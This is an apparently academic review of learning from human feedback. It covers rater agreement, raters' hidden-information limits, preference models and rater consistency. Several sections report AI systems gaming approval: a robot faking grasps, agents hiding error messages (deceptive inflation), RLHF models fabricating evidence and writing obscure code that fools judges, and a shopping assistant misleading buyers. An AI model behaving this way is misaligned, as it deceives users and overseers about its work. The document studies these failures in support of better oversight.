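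These contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A second group from the same suppliers, who took no screening test and supplied no training data, agreed with each other 77% of the time. Screening did not visibly increase agreement, although the comparison was not designed to measure its effect. The second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first.

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. Part of this advantage came from the example answers contractors wrote for the imitation step, and GPT-3 was a weak baseline because nobody had trained it to follow instructions. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples of the desired behaviour, the share of comparisons in which raters preferred InstructGPT fell to 71%. Still, raters preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original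 GPT-3 with 175 billion.

InstructGPT improved on GPT-3 in more than general appeal. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It did not improve on tests of social bias. It also hedged too much on simple questions, which the researchers suspected was because they had asked raters to reward humility about uncertain matters.

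In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The workers talked with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn, and chose the more helpful one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and marked the more harmful reply. The researchers hoped that a large and varied set of judgements would be as useful as a smaller one with stricter checks.

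The researchers selected workers for how well they wrote and how interesting their conversations were, rather than for their labels, on the theory that such people would also be good judges. Early in the project, about 20 workers on Mechanical Turk had produced some 80% of the data, so the crowd was fairly small. The researchers later found that they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, which they called poor.

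| Study | Who judged | How researchers selected them | Agreement on pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Freelancers and staff of labelling companies | Paid training, then a minimum for speed and agreement | 72% among raters; 73% with researchers across the training data |
| Ouyang and colleagues | About 40 contractors | Screening test, including agreement with researchers | 73% among raters |
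| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers and freelancers | Spot checks of their writing | 63% with researchers |

The assistant improved anyway. Crowdworkers preferred its replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from this because they doubted that the test represented real tasks.

Averaging may explain why labels of such modest quality were enough. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries using the majority view of three raters instead of a single answer, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. This is about what one would expect if, on every pair, 83% of people would choose the same summary. Two people would then agree 72% of the time (0.83² + 0.17² = 0.72), and a majority of three would agree with a fourth person 78% of the time. A reward model fitted to tens of thousands of answers can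 also average over people and over similar examples. Anthropic's largest such model was trained on crowdworkers' answers, yet it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. The arithmetic is the same whether the other 17% made a mistake or wanted something different, so averaging can also remove a real minority preference.

Much of this evidence is circular, because similar people supplied the training data and graded the result. The 2019 study had already called this kind of evaluation "perilous", since it shows that a model has learned to please its raters but not that pleasing them was the right aim. The unscreened raters for InstructGPT and the tests for made-up facts partly address this problem, but neither is as independent as the hidden scores in the robot and game experiments.

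### What lay judgements still add

Developers can now ask a language model to compare responses, which is much cheaper. People still contribute something on some questions, including those in a study of advertising. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 258 chatbot conversations and inserted an advertisement into the answer at one of four points, from before the first sentence to after the last. Annotators compared the versions on six questions that require no professional training, such as which read more smoothly, which felt less manipulative and which they preferred overall.

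The study collected 18,576 judgements, half of them with the advertisement labelled as sponsored. People tended to dislike the placements that made an advertisement most noticeable, and the label shifted their preferred placement towards the end of the answer. Estimates of the preferred positions from two random halves of the data were nearly identical.

Eight leading language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did not reproduce these preferences. Even the most consistent one changed about a quarter of its decisions when the researchers swapped the order of the two versions. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, predicted people's answers better than all eight after training on part of the human data. The large models had no such training, and some of the small model's advantage may come from learning annotators' mundane habits, such as how often they call a tie. But the result shows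 that the human judgements contained information that prompting the large models did not supply.

Human and machine labels can also complement each other. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed a way to choose which comparisons people should label and which an AI should, and the mixed labels gave better reward models than either source alone. As *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) points out, Miranda and colleagues tested the reward models themselves and their use in picking the best of several answers, which leaves open whether the advantage carries over to training a policy.

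### What the successes have in common

In nearly all these cases, a rater could see what made one option better. Raters could see whether Ant was standing, and they could check a summary against the Reddit post. InstructGPT made up fewer facts on tasks where the prompt included the source text. Researchers chose many of the tasks with this in mind. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to turn into rules, and picked conversation because it is familiar. Stiennon and colleagues kept only Reddit forums that the general public could understand, and about two thirds of the posts were about relationships. Ouyang and colleagues generally told contractors to skip evaluations for which they lacked the expertise. This selection was sensible, but it means that the successes are little evidence of how well lay raters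 would judge the requests they skipped or never saw.

The judgements also took less time than producing the behaviour would have, which matters because the method needs so many of them. Raters compared a pair of clips in a few seconds. The training data for summaries took thousands of hours of raters' time, or at least about two minutes per comparison. A company can afford 60,000 comparisons at that rate, but not if each one takes an afternoon to check.

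High agreement seems to be the least strict of the conditions. Anthropic succeeded with 63% agreement because individual disagreements partly cancel out as long as most people lean the same way. They don't cancel out when raters share a preference that the developer lacks, as when raters in the 2019 summarisation work favoured copied sentences. A shared preference can also be mistaken. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but the researchers didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and the crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that did not work.

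## What raters cannot see or check

The simulated robots in the 2017 experiments came with built-in rewards that deducted points for large torques, the twisting forces that motors apply at a robot's joints. Two clips can look much the same even if one robot uses far more torque, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties before asking anyone to compare clips. This was fair to the raters, but it meant the hidden scores covered only what a viewer could see. The good results on those tasks are therefore no evidence that people could have taught a robot to limit its torque.

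In the same year, OpenAI described a robot that was meant to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. Raters had no evidence about torque, but they could be confident and wrong about the robot hand, so more feedback of the same kind would only have reinforced the behaviour. Somebody had to notice the problem and work out what the image didn't show before it could be fixed.

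In both cases the rater lacked a fact. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, distinguish this from having the full record but being unable to evaluate it, as can happen with a long attempt at a mathematical proof. A better camera angle would expose the robot hand but wouldn't help anyone evaluate the proof. In practice the two problems can overlap. A rater given one minute for a log that takes an hour to read will miss most of it, even though the full log is available.

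### How hiding a failure can pay

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF does when raters see only part of what happened. In their model, a rater sees an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief about the full history s that produced it. The rater then judges the observation by its average value under that belief:

apparent value of o = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

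Here B(s | o) is the probability the rater assigns to history s after seeing o, G(s) is how good that history really is, and the sum runs over all possible histories. The rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with apparent value in place of the score. Ordinary RLHF ignores the rater's belief and treats each answer as a judgement of what really happened. With unlimited comparisons, the learned reward therefore matches the apparent value up to a constant, and training produces whatever looks best to the rater.

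As an illustration, suppose an agent has to install a program. Success is worth 5 and failure −5. A failed installation normally prints an error message. When the report is clean, the rater thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation worked, so a clean report scores

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−5) = 3

A failure with a visible error scores −5, but the same failure scores 3 if the agent suppresses the error message. The agent gains 8 points by hiding the failure, even though the user still doesn't have the program.

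This can happen even when the rater isn't gullible. Suppose the agent succeeds 80% of the time and hides every failure. Then 80% of its clean reports come from successes, and the rater's average score of 3 is exactly right. But an equally capable agent that showed its errors to the same rater would average only 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−5) = 1.4, so training would favour the agent that hides them.

With the same numbers, the agent also has an incentive to show too much. A real success with a clean report is worth 5 to the user, but the rater has doubts and scores it 3. Suppose the agent can remove those doubts by printing a long log, and that having to read the log reduces the value to the user by 1. The rater scores this result 4, so training favours the long log over the clean report, and the user gets 4 instead of 5.

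Lang and colleagues call these two failures deceptive inflation and overjustification, and define them using two kinds of error. Overestimation error is the amount by which a behaviour's apparent value exceeds its true value, and underestimation error is the amount by which apparent value falls short of true value. Each is zero when the error runs the other way, and both are averaged over everything a policy does. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error is higher and it looks better to the rater. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error is lower and it is truly worse. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

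Lang and colleagues illustrate why giving the rater more information can be bad with the example of a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning what to do next. Explaining the work in detail for the whole hour would inform the adviser better but leave the student worse off.

Their main theorem compares two policies. One is truly the best but does not have the highest apparent value. The other has the highest apparent value but is not truly the best. If the same history always produces the same observation, and raters choose as the model assumes, then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the policy that is best. The proof rests on a simple identity, in which every term is a policy's average:

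apparent value − true value = overestimation error − underestimation error

The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the policy that is actually best, so the gap between its apparent and true value is larger. That gap equals overestimation error minus underestimation error, so the policy that looks best must have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error, or both. A higher overestimation error in a policy that looks better is called deceptive inflation, and a lower underestimation error in a policy that is worse is called overjustification.

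The theorem does not give the size of either effect, and it concerns the best policy for the learned reward, which real training may never reach. It also assumes that the rater's beliefs stay the same whatever the agent does. Lang and colleagues note that a perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaves would get the average value right without seeing anything, but no real rater meets both conditions. The problem also affects direct preference optimisation, which fits the same answers without a separate reward model.

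Lang and colleagues checked the theory on two toy installation tasks with a simulated rater. In one, the agent could add a command that discarded error messages, and in the other it could switch on verbose logging. As they varied how suspicious the rater was, the agent's behaviour changed where the theory predicted, except at four settings in the logging task.

### What a model of the rater can recover

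A developer who knew what raters believed could correct the learned reward. In the installation example, the comparisons imply a gap of 8 points between a clean report and a visible failure, and ordinary RLHF gives every clean report those 8 points, even if it hides a failure. Suppose the developer knows that raters take a clean report to mean success 80% of the time, and that a hidden failure is as bad as a visible one. The 8 points are then 80% of the true gap between success and failure, so the true gap is 10. The corrected reward gives 10 points to a success and none to a hidden failure.

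Without the assumption about hidden failures, the comparisons establish only that the values of success and hidden failure average 3, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Values of 5 for success and −5 for hidden failure fit, but so do 3 and 3, or 1 and 11. An agent trained on the last pair would try to fail and hide it. More comparisons wouldn't help, because raters can't tell a success from a hidden failure.

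Lang and colleagues call this leftover uncertainty the ambiguity. Two sets of values are indistinguishable if the difference between them averages to the same constant under every belief the raters hold. The researchers proved that, even with unlimited data and perfect knowledge of those beliefs, no learning method can choose between such sets without further assumptions. Their error-hiding task has this ambiguity because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent added the command that discards errors. Their logging task has no ambiguity, so the raters' answers determine the true values up to a constant.

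In four test settings, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three and failed in the fourth because of the ambiguity. Lang and colleagues attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the theory had predicted ambiguity there too. They also proved that, without ambiguity, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the learned values.

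All of this used a simulated rater whose beliefs the researchers had set. Real people's beliefs are much harder to find out, and nobody imagines every possible history of a computer system before judging a log. Lang and Forré propose modelling beliefs about a smaller number of features, such as whether the hand is holding the ball. If a developer knew that a rater had mistaken hovering for grasping, the developer could count the rater's approval in favour of grasping. In principle, the approach could also help when raters misjudge something they can see. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of large AI models to approximate the features people use, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

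### When the material is there but the time is not

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025) reports the best-known experiment on raters who have the material but struggle to check it. The experiment used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a programming puzzle. A program counted as correct if it passed all the official tests for its puzzle, an average of 34.

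The researchers recruited 35 people from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers, and 10 computer science and electronics students to judge the programs. Those judging answers had three minutes for each, with the passage in front of them, though most people would need about 15 minutes to read the whole passage. Those judging programs had ten minutes for each and could run them on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

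For the question task, the researchers trained two models, one using a reward model fitted to people's ratings of arguments and the other using a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, the comparison site later renamed LMArena. For programming, they had too few human ratings to fit a reward model. In a pilot study, judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers based the reward on whether a program passed the two easiest official tests. This reward predicted the judges' ratings almost as well as one judge's ratings predicted another's.

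| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs judged correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In all three cases, the models became more convincing, but their correctness barely changed. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which questions the model could answer don't distort it.

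After training, the question-answering models made up more plausible evidence, picked quotations that seemed to support the wrong answer, and contradicted themselves less often. Programs from the trained models were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges relied more on running tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test its judge wrote but only 27% of the official ones, while the untrained model's program failed the judge's first test but passed 58% of the official ones.

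Wen and colleagues also trained models using true correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved, and judges accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after training on the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, not reinforcement learning itself, made the models misleading.

### The dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and argued that much of the effect came from an unrealistic set-up. In the question task, the reward models didn't receive the passage. They received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was. The code also cut the language model's copy of the passage to under 500 tokens. GPT-4o, which Chandna and colleagues used to check the results, rated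 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. A model without that information can't learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to argue persuasively.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full passages, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model and prompts but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full passages therefore account for most of the learning, but the original decline in accuracy seems to have depended partly on the model or prompt.

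Wen's team told the critics that it had limited the available information deliberately, because real evaluators often lack information too. This is reasonable to study, but the original paper presented its pipeline as standard practice and did not mention these restrictions. A developer who found that a model couldn't see the text it was answering questions about would normally treat that as a bug.

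The human measurements still support a narrower claim. In the question task, training rewarded arguments that persuaded a judge with no access to the passage, and those arguments then fooled people who had the passage but little time to read it. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so it is still unknown how often their repaired model would fool people. They also did not retrain the programming model, but they found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. The programming result seems the stronger of the two, because these faults are less severe than those in the question task and a reward that checks only two easy tests imitates a hurried judge fairly well.

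The critics accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products trained on user feedback. They doubt that Wen and colleagues measured how strong the effect is when developers train on paid raters' judgements in the normal way. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some further evidence that a model can gain approval while becoming less honest. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On a shopping benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

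### More time

Giving raters more time is the obvious remedy when they can see the material but have not checked it properly. It does not help when facts are hidden, because a rater who watches the robot hand from the same angle for longer still cannot see them.

There is little evidence on how much extra time helps raters. In the programming study, judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original ones (558 seconds against 540) and still made more mistakes. The programs had also become harder to judge, so this doesn't show that extra time is useless, but it does suggest that raters won't automatically slow down enough to make up for the added difficulty.

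*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging figures. Researchers at Google DeepMind had lay raters from the recruitment site Prolific check whether sentences written by the AI model Gemini were accurate. In the first round, unassisted raters checked 25.2 sentences an hour and were right 75.1% of the time. In a later round with the same pool of people, unassisted accuracy was 82.7%, and the average pace across four experiments, some with AI help, was 13.0 sentences an hour. That is roughly 4.6 minutes per sentence, up from 2.4, but the raters had also had more practice, so the improvement can't be attributed to the extra time alone.

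If the extra time did produce the whole improvement, it would also halve the number of answers. In an hour, the faster raters would give about 19 correct answers and 6 wrong ones, and the slower raters about 11 correct and 2 wrong. The faster raters' answers might be better for training if the mistakes are random and average out, but a slower, more careful check is worth the extra time if the mistakes are all the same kind of plausible error.

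### Critiques written by an AI

An AI can also point out possible flaws, so the rater has the easier job of deciding whether each one is real. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites an experiment in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read critiques written by a model. Critiques help mainly with material that raters can see but would struggle to check. They can reveal a hidden fact only if the AI has access to something the rater doesn't, such as the full log or the web.

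Judging a critique may also be easier than judging the original answer. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), a small model correctly answered 46% of a set of Chinese university entrance maths questions. People who critiqued its answers reached 53%, and people who judged critiques of the answers reached 56%, which still left them wrong on 44% of the questions. On an English exam with a larger model, answering a question took people 22 minutes on average, while judging critiques of the answers took 15.

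Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an AI's help make raters more accurate. Their fact-checking assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence level. On 280 hard sentences, where the AI's confidence in its verdict was low, lay raters without help were right 69.3% of the time. With only the search results and quotations, they were right 73.3% of the time. No other combination clearly improved accuracy, and neither did showing raters two AI arguments for opposite verdicts.

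Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy from 71% to as much as 86% on sentences where the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate than they would have been alone where it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. The quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and raters did no worse where it was wrong. In this task, the search supplied facts that raters had not seen, and raters evaluated those facts themselves.

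By the later round, when the raters had become better at the task, the quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and the full output with verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than when they worked alone. A developer who tests an assistant on new raters may therefore not notice that it makes experienced raters less accurate.

### Feedback after the consequences

Some facts are hidden from raters only because they haven't happened yet. A customer who has just spoken to a shopping assistant doesn't know whether the television it recommended will have the right resolution. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposed collecting feedback after the rater has seen the outcome. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes harmful, so a second AI model simulates what the customer would do and what would follow. The rater sees this simulated outcome before judging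 the conversation.

Even an imperfect simulation can remove much of the incentive to mislead. With ordinary feedback, the assistant can raise its rating by making the customer too optimistic. With simulated hindsight, a false claim about the television doesn't improve the simulated outcome, because the model that produces the outcome doesn't use the assistant's claims as evidence.

Liang and colleagues trained one assistant on immediate feedback and another on hindsight feedback, both from a large language model instead of human raters. They then recruited 200 people to test the assistants. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only through the assistant. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement.

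| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The true benefit was −1 for a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible purchase scored 1. Ratings collected before the outcome were almost the same for the two assistants. One of them left customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing, and a thumbs-up button at the end of the conversation would not have revealed this difference.

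The effect also appeared outside shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, the original model averaged 0.44, the model trained on immediate feedback 0.43, and the model trained on hindsight feedback 0.50.

The shopping task suited the method well because each product had a table of true features, so the outcome of a purchase was easy to determine. Simulating the outcomes of medical or financial advice would be much harder. Hindsight also gives raters missing facts but not expertise. A customer can tell whether a television has the right resolution, but someone who receives a program with a security flaw may use it for years without noticing, and would need an expert to recognise the flaw even if someone pointed it out.

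Revealing only some outcomes may not be enough to discourage hiding failures, as the installation example shows. If an inspection exposes half of all hidden failures, hiding one scores 3 half the time and −5 the other half. The average is −1, which is still better than the −5 for admitting the failure. To make hiding score worse than admitting, raters would have to deduct more than 8 extra points whenever they caught it. If inspections exposed 90% of hidden failures, deducting 1 extra point would be enough.

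## How people choose and how the model assumes they choose

The usual way of fitting a reward model assumes that raters add up the reward within each clip and ignore where the clip leads, and that they make fewer mistakes as the gap between the two totals grows. Raters may not choose this way even when they can see everything that matters in both clips. If either assumption is wrong, the model will infer the wrong preferences from even careful, honest answers.

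### What a clip earns and where it leads

Researchers call the total reward inside a clip its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best behaviour available from its starting point. When actions have predictable results,

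regret = V*(start) − [ sum of rewards in the clip + V*(end) ]

where V* is the total reward that the best possible policy would collect from that point on. A clip in which every move is the best available has a regret of 0. Both models use the logistic function σ, but apply it to different quantities:

partial return: P(1 beats 2) = σ( sum of rewards in 1 − sum of rewards in 2 )

regret: P(1 beats 2) = σ( regret of 2 − regret of 1 )

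Suppose a van loses 1 point for every move until it reaches a goal five moves away. In one clip it makes two moves towards the goal, and in another it makes two moves away. Both clips earn −2, so the partial return model predicts an even split. The best possible total from the start is −5. The first clip ends three moves from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven moves away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of choices will favour the first clip.

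Adding a coin worth 1 point to the last square of the wrong-way clip raises the clip's total to −1 and lowers its regret to 3. The partial return model now predicts that 73% of choices will favour this clip, while the regret model predicts that 95% will favour the other one.

Knox and colleagues tested both models with a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. A van earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost small amounts along the road. Workers on Mechanical Turk learned these values as sums of money, drove the van, and then each judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Removing people who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 judgements from 50 workers.

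The regret model described people's choices better than the partial return model, but neither predicted individual choices well. On judgements not used to fit the models, the average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. With these losses, the regret model typically gave the workers' actual answers a probability of about 57% and the partial return model about 54%, against 50% for guessing.

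The researchers then fitted a reward under each model and worked out the best policy for it. With about 180 judgements or more, both rewards always led to near-optimal driving. With 18 to 90 judgements, the regret-based reward did so more often. This advantage looks modest, but Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the partial return model's results. Without that batch, that model's policies did worse than driving at random.

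The partial return model needed the second batch of comparisons because its predictions for clips of equal length stay the same if every step's reward rises by the same amount. For these clips, it predicts the same preferences whether the reward per move is −1 or +1, but a van rewarded with +1 per move does best by never arriving. More comparisons between clips of equal length can't rule out the +1 reward, but the second batch included pairs in which one clip ended early, and these can. The regret model doesn't have this problem, because changing the reward this way alters which moves are best and therefore alters its predictions.

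The two models predict the same choices between single chatbot answers, because both answers start from the same prompt and end the exchange. Their predictions differ for robots, games and long conversations, where one step sets up the next. The 2017 Enduro result is consistent with this, since contractors rewarded progress towards overtaking before the agent had overtaken any cars.

The regret model also makes a demanding assumption, that the rater can recognise the best behaviour. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A rater wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, close to the treasure, and so prefers a clip in which it steps left. A program that is given the true map and assumes the rater chooses by regret will infer that there is something valuable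 at the left edge.

Their alternative scores a clip by its bootstrapped return, the sum of its rewards plus the rater's estimate of later rewards. The program fits the rewards and the estimates separately, so it can attribute the choice to a false belief about the map. Marklund and Van Roy support this with a proof and computed examples, but they did not test it on people, whose beliefs may be less consistent than the theory requires.

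### Changing the raters instead of the model

A developer can also keep the model and try to make people choose as it assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried this with the same delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They showed each clip's partial return or regret beside it, trained people to work out one of these quantities, or reworded the question. The table gives the share of answers that matched each model's prediction in a control group and in a group steered towards that model.

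| Intervention | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Displaying the quantity | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

The display had a large effect, but developers can't use it in practice because it requires the true reward, which is what they are trying to learn. Rewording the question takes no extra work. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" raised the match with partial return by about 10 points, but asking which path reflected better decision-making did not raise the match with regret.

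In every control group, people's choices matched regret more often than partial return, which supports the earlier study. But each group had only nine or ten people, except in the display experiment, which had about 40. The researchers also removed 19 of 49 people from the first training experiment and 33 of 60 from the rewording experiment for failing comprehension or attention checks. The results therefore describe the roughly half of recruits who understood a fairly simple game.

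Better conformity to the preference model usually led to better rewards. The exception was people trained to follow partial return in the original game. They did follow it, but training them did not remove the defect in the model, and the rewards fitted to their answers performed poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues traced this at least partly to a lack of pairs in which one clip ended early. Adding 50 such pairs, labelled by a program, improved the results.

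It is also doubtful whether trained raters are still reporting a preference. For the partial return group, the researchers changed the on-screen question to which path had the highest "score so far", which is a sum. When asked how often they agreed that the higher-scoring path was better, these raters gave an average answer of 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average for raters trained on regret was 6.3. Raters in the partial return group probably gave many answers that they would not have given without the training.

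Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they changed how people turn their values into answers, not the values themselves. Their experiments can't really test this, because all the participants had learned the same point values and had no goals of their own that the training could change. In a real project, a trained rater would still judge what is good or bad within a clip, and the program needs that judgement. But the rater's answer would no longer mean "I would rather have this one", and a developer should not present it that way.

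### Simulated raters and a real crowd

Much research on learning from comparisons avoids these difficulties by using synthetic labels from a program instead of people's answers. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared such a program with a crowd. A simulated two-legged robot had to learn to stand, walk or run from 1,000 labelled pairs per task. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority answer became the label.

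The table gives each agent's performance as a fraction of what an agent trained on the task's built-in reward achieved over the same period of training.

| Task | After one round: crowd | After one round: program | After the last round: crowd | After the last round: program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

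The crowd did better at the start, when the robot was mostly flailing. At this stage the crowd and the program labelled the same pairs of clips, but their labels matched on only 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Some of the mismatch came from ties, which the crowd often declared and the program never did. Metcalf and colleagues think the ties helped, which is plausible because a program that must rank two useless clips may teach the robot a distinction that doesn't matter.

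By the end, the program's labels were better, especially for standing. Meanwhile, agreement within the crowd had risen from poor (about 0.1) to moderate (0.45), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was not a reliable guide to useful labels at the start either. Training only on the first-round pairs with the most agreement gave a walking score of 0.56, compared with 0.87 for pairs picked at random.

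Occasional slips are unlikely to explain the crowd's poor final result. If each person independently picked the right clip 60% of the time, a majority of 50 would be right on about 90% of pairs. More likely, the crowd shared either a trouble telling good standing from slightly better standing or a different idea of good standing. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the same built-in reward graded the robots and generated the program's labels, so a robot that looked perfectly upright to everyone could still have received a lower score.

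This suggests that results from studies using only simulated raters are a fair guide to early learning but can be too optimistic about the finished agent. On the standing task, the simulated result was more than 50% higher than the human one. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that synthetic labels are still good enough for developing and comparing methods. Their evidence on comparing methods is thin, because they used only one learning method and did not check whether two methods would rank in the same order with human labels as with synthetic ones.

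### The same rater, asked again

A simulated rater of this kind always answers the same question the same way. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to judge pairs of chatbot answers they had judged before, and they preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so in 74% of comparisons where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better".

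This much inconsistency is compatible with the usual model. A person who has an 80% chance of choosing one answer, independently each time, will repeat their choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Strong preferences were more stable, which also fits the assumption that errors become rarer as the gap grows, though with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance. Stability also depends on the question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people who rated how similar two texts were gave highly stable answers after a delay, even with the order reversed.

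One person's numerical ratings of the same material can vary far more than a weak preference would explain. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked in two public datasets for cases where one person had rated the same or nearly the same material more than once. The scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of these pairs of ratings in one dataset and 36% in the other. One person gave a chatbot's stock reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave two requests for help sabotaging a reactor's safety systems harmfulness scores of 100 and 0, although the requests differed only in wording.

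Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no preference until someone asks for one, and then build one from whatever stands out. That is plausible for a greeting, where there is little to prefer. They accept that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes more direct than answering a question about abstract preferences, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Their figures come from numerical scores, often on contested subjects, so they may not apply to ordinary comparisons.

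People may also not reliably remember choices they have just made. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare chatbot answers and then explain their choices. On some trials, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as the one they had picked. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some justified the answer they had rejected. The result casts doubt on written explanations more than on the choices, because a person can choose sensibly and then forget which answer they picked.

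The order in which options appear can affect people's choices when they have little other basis for choosing. Wu cites an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. The options in real comparisons usually differ, so the effect there should be smaller.

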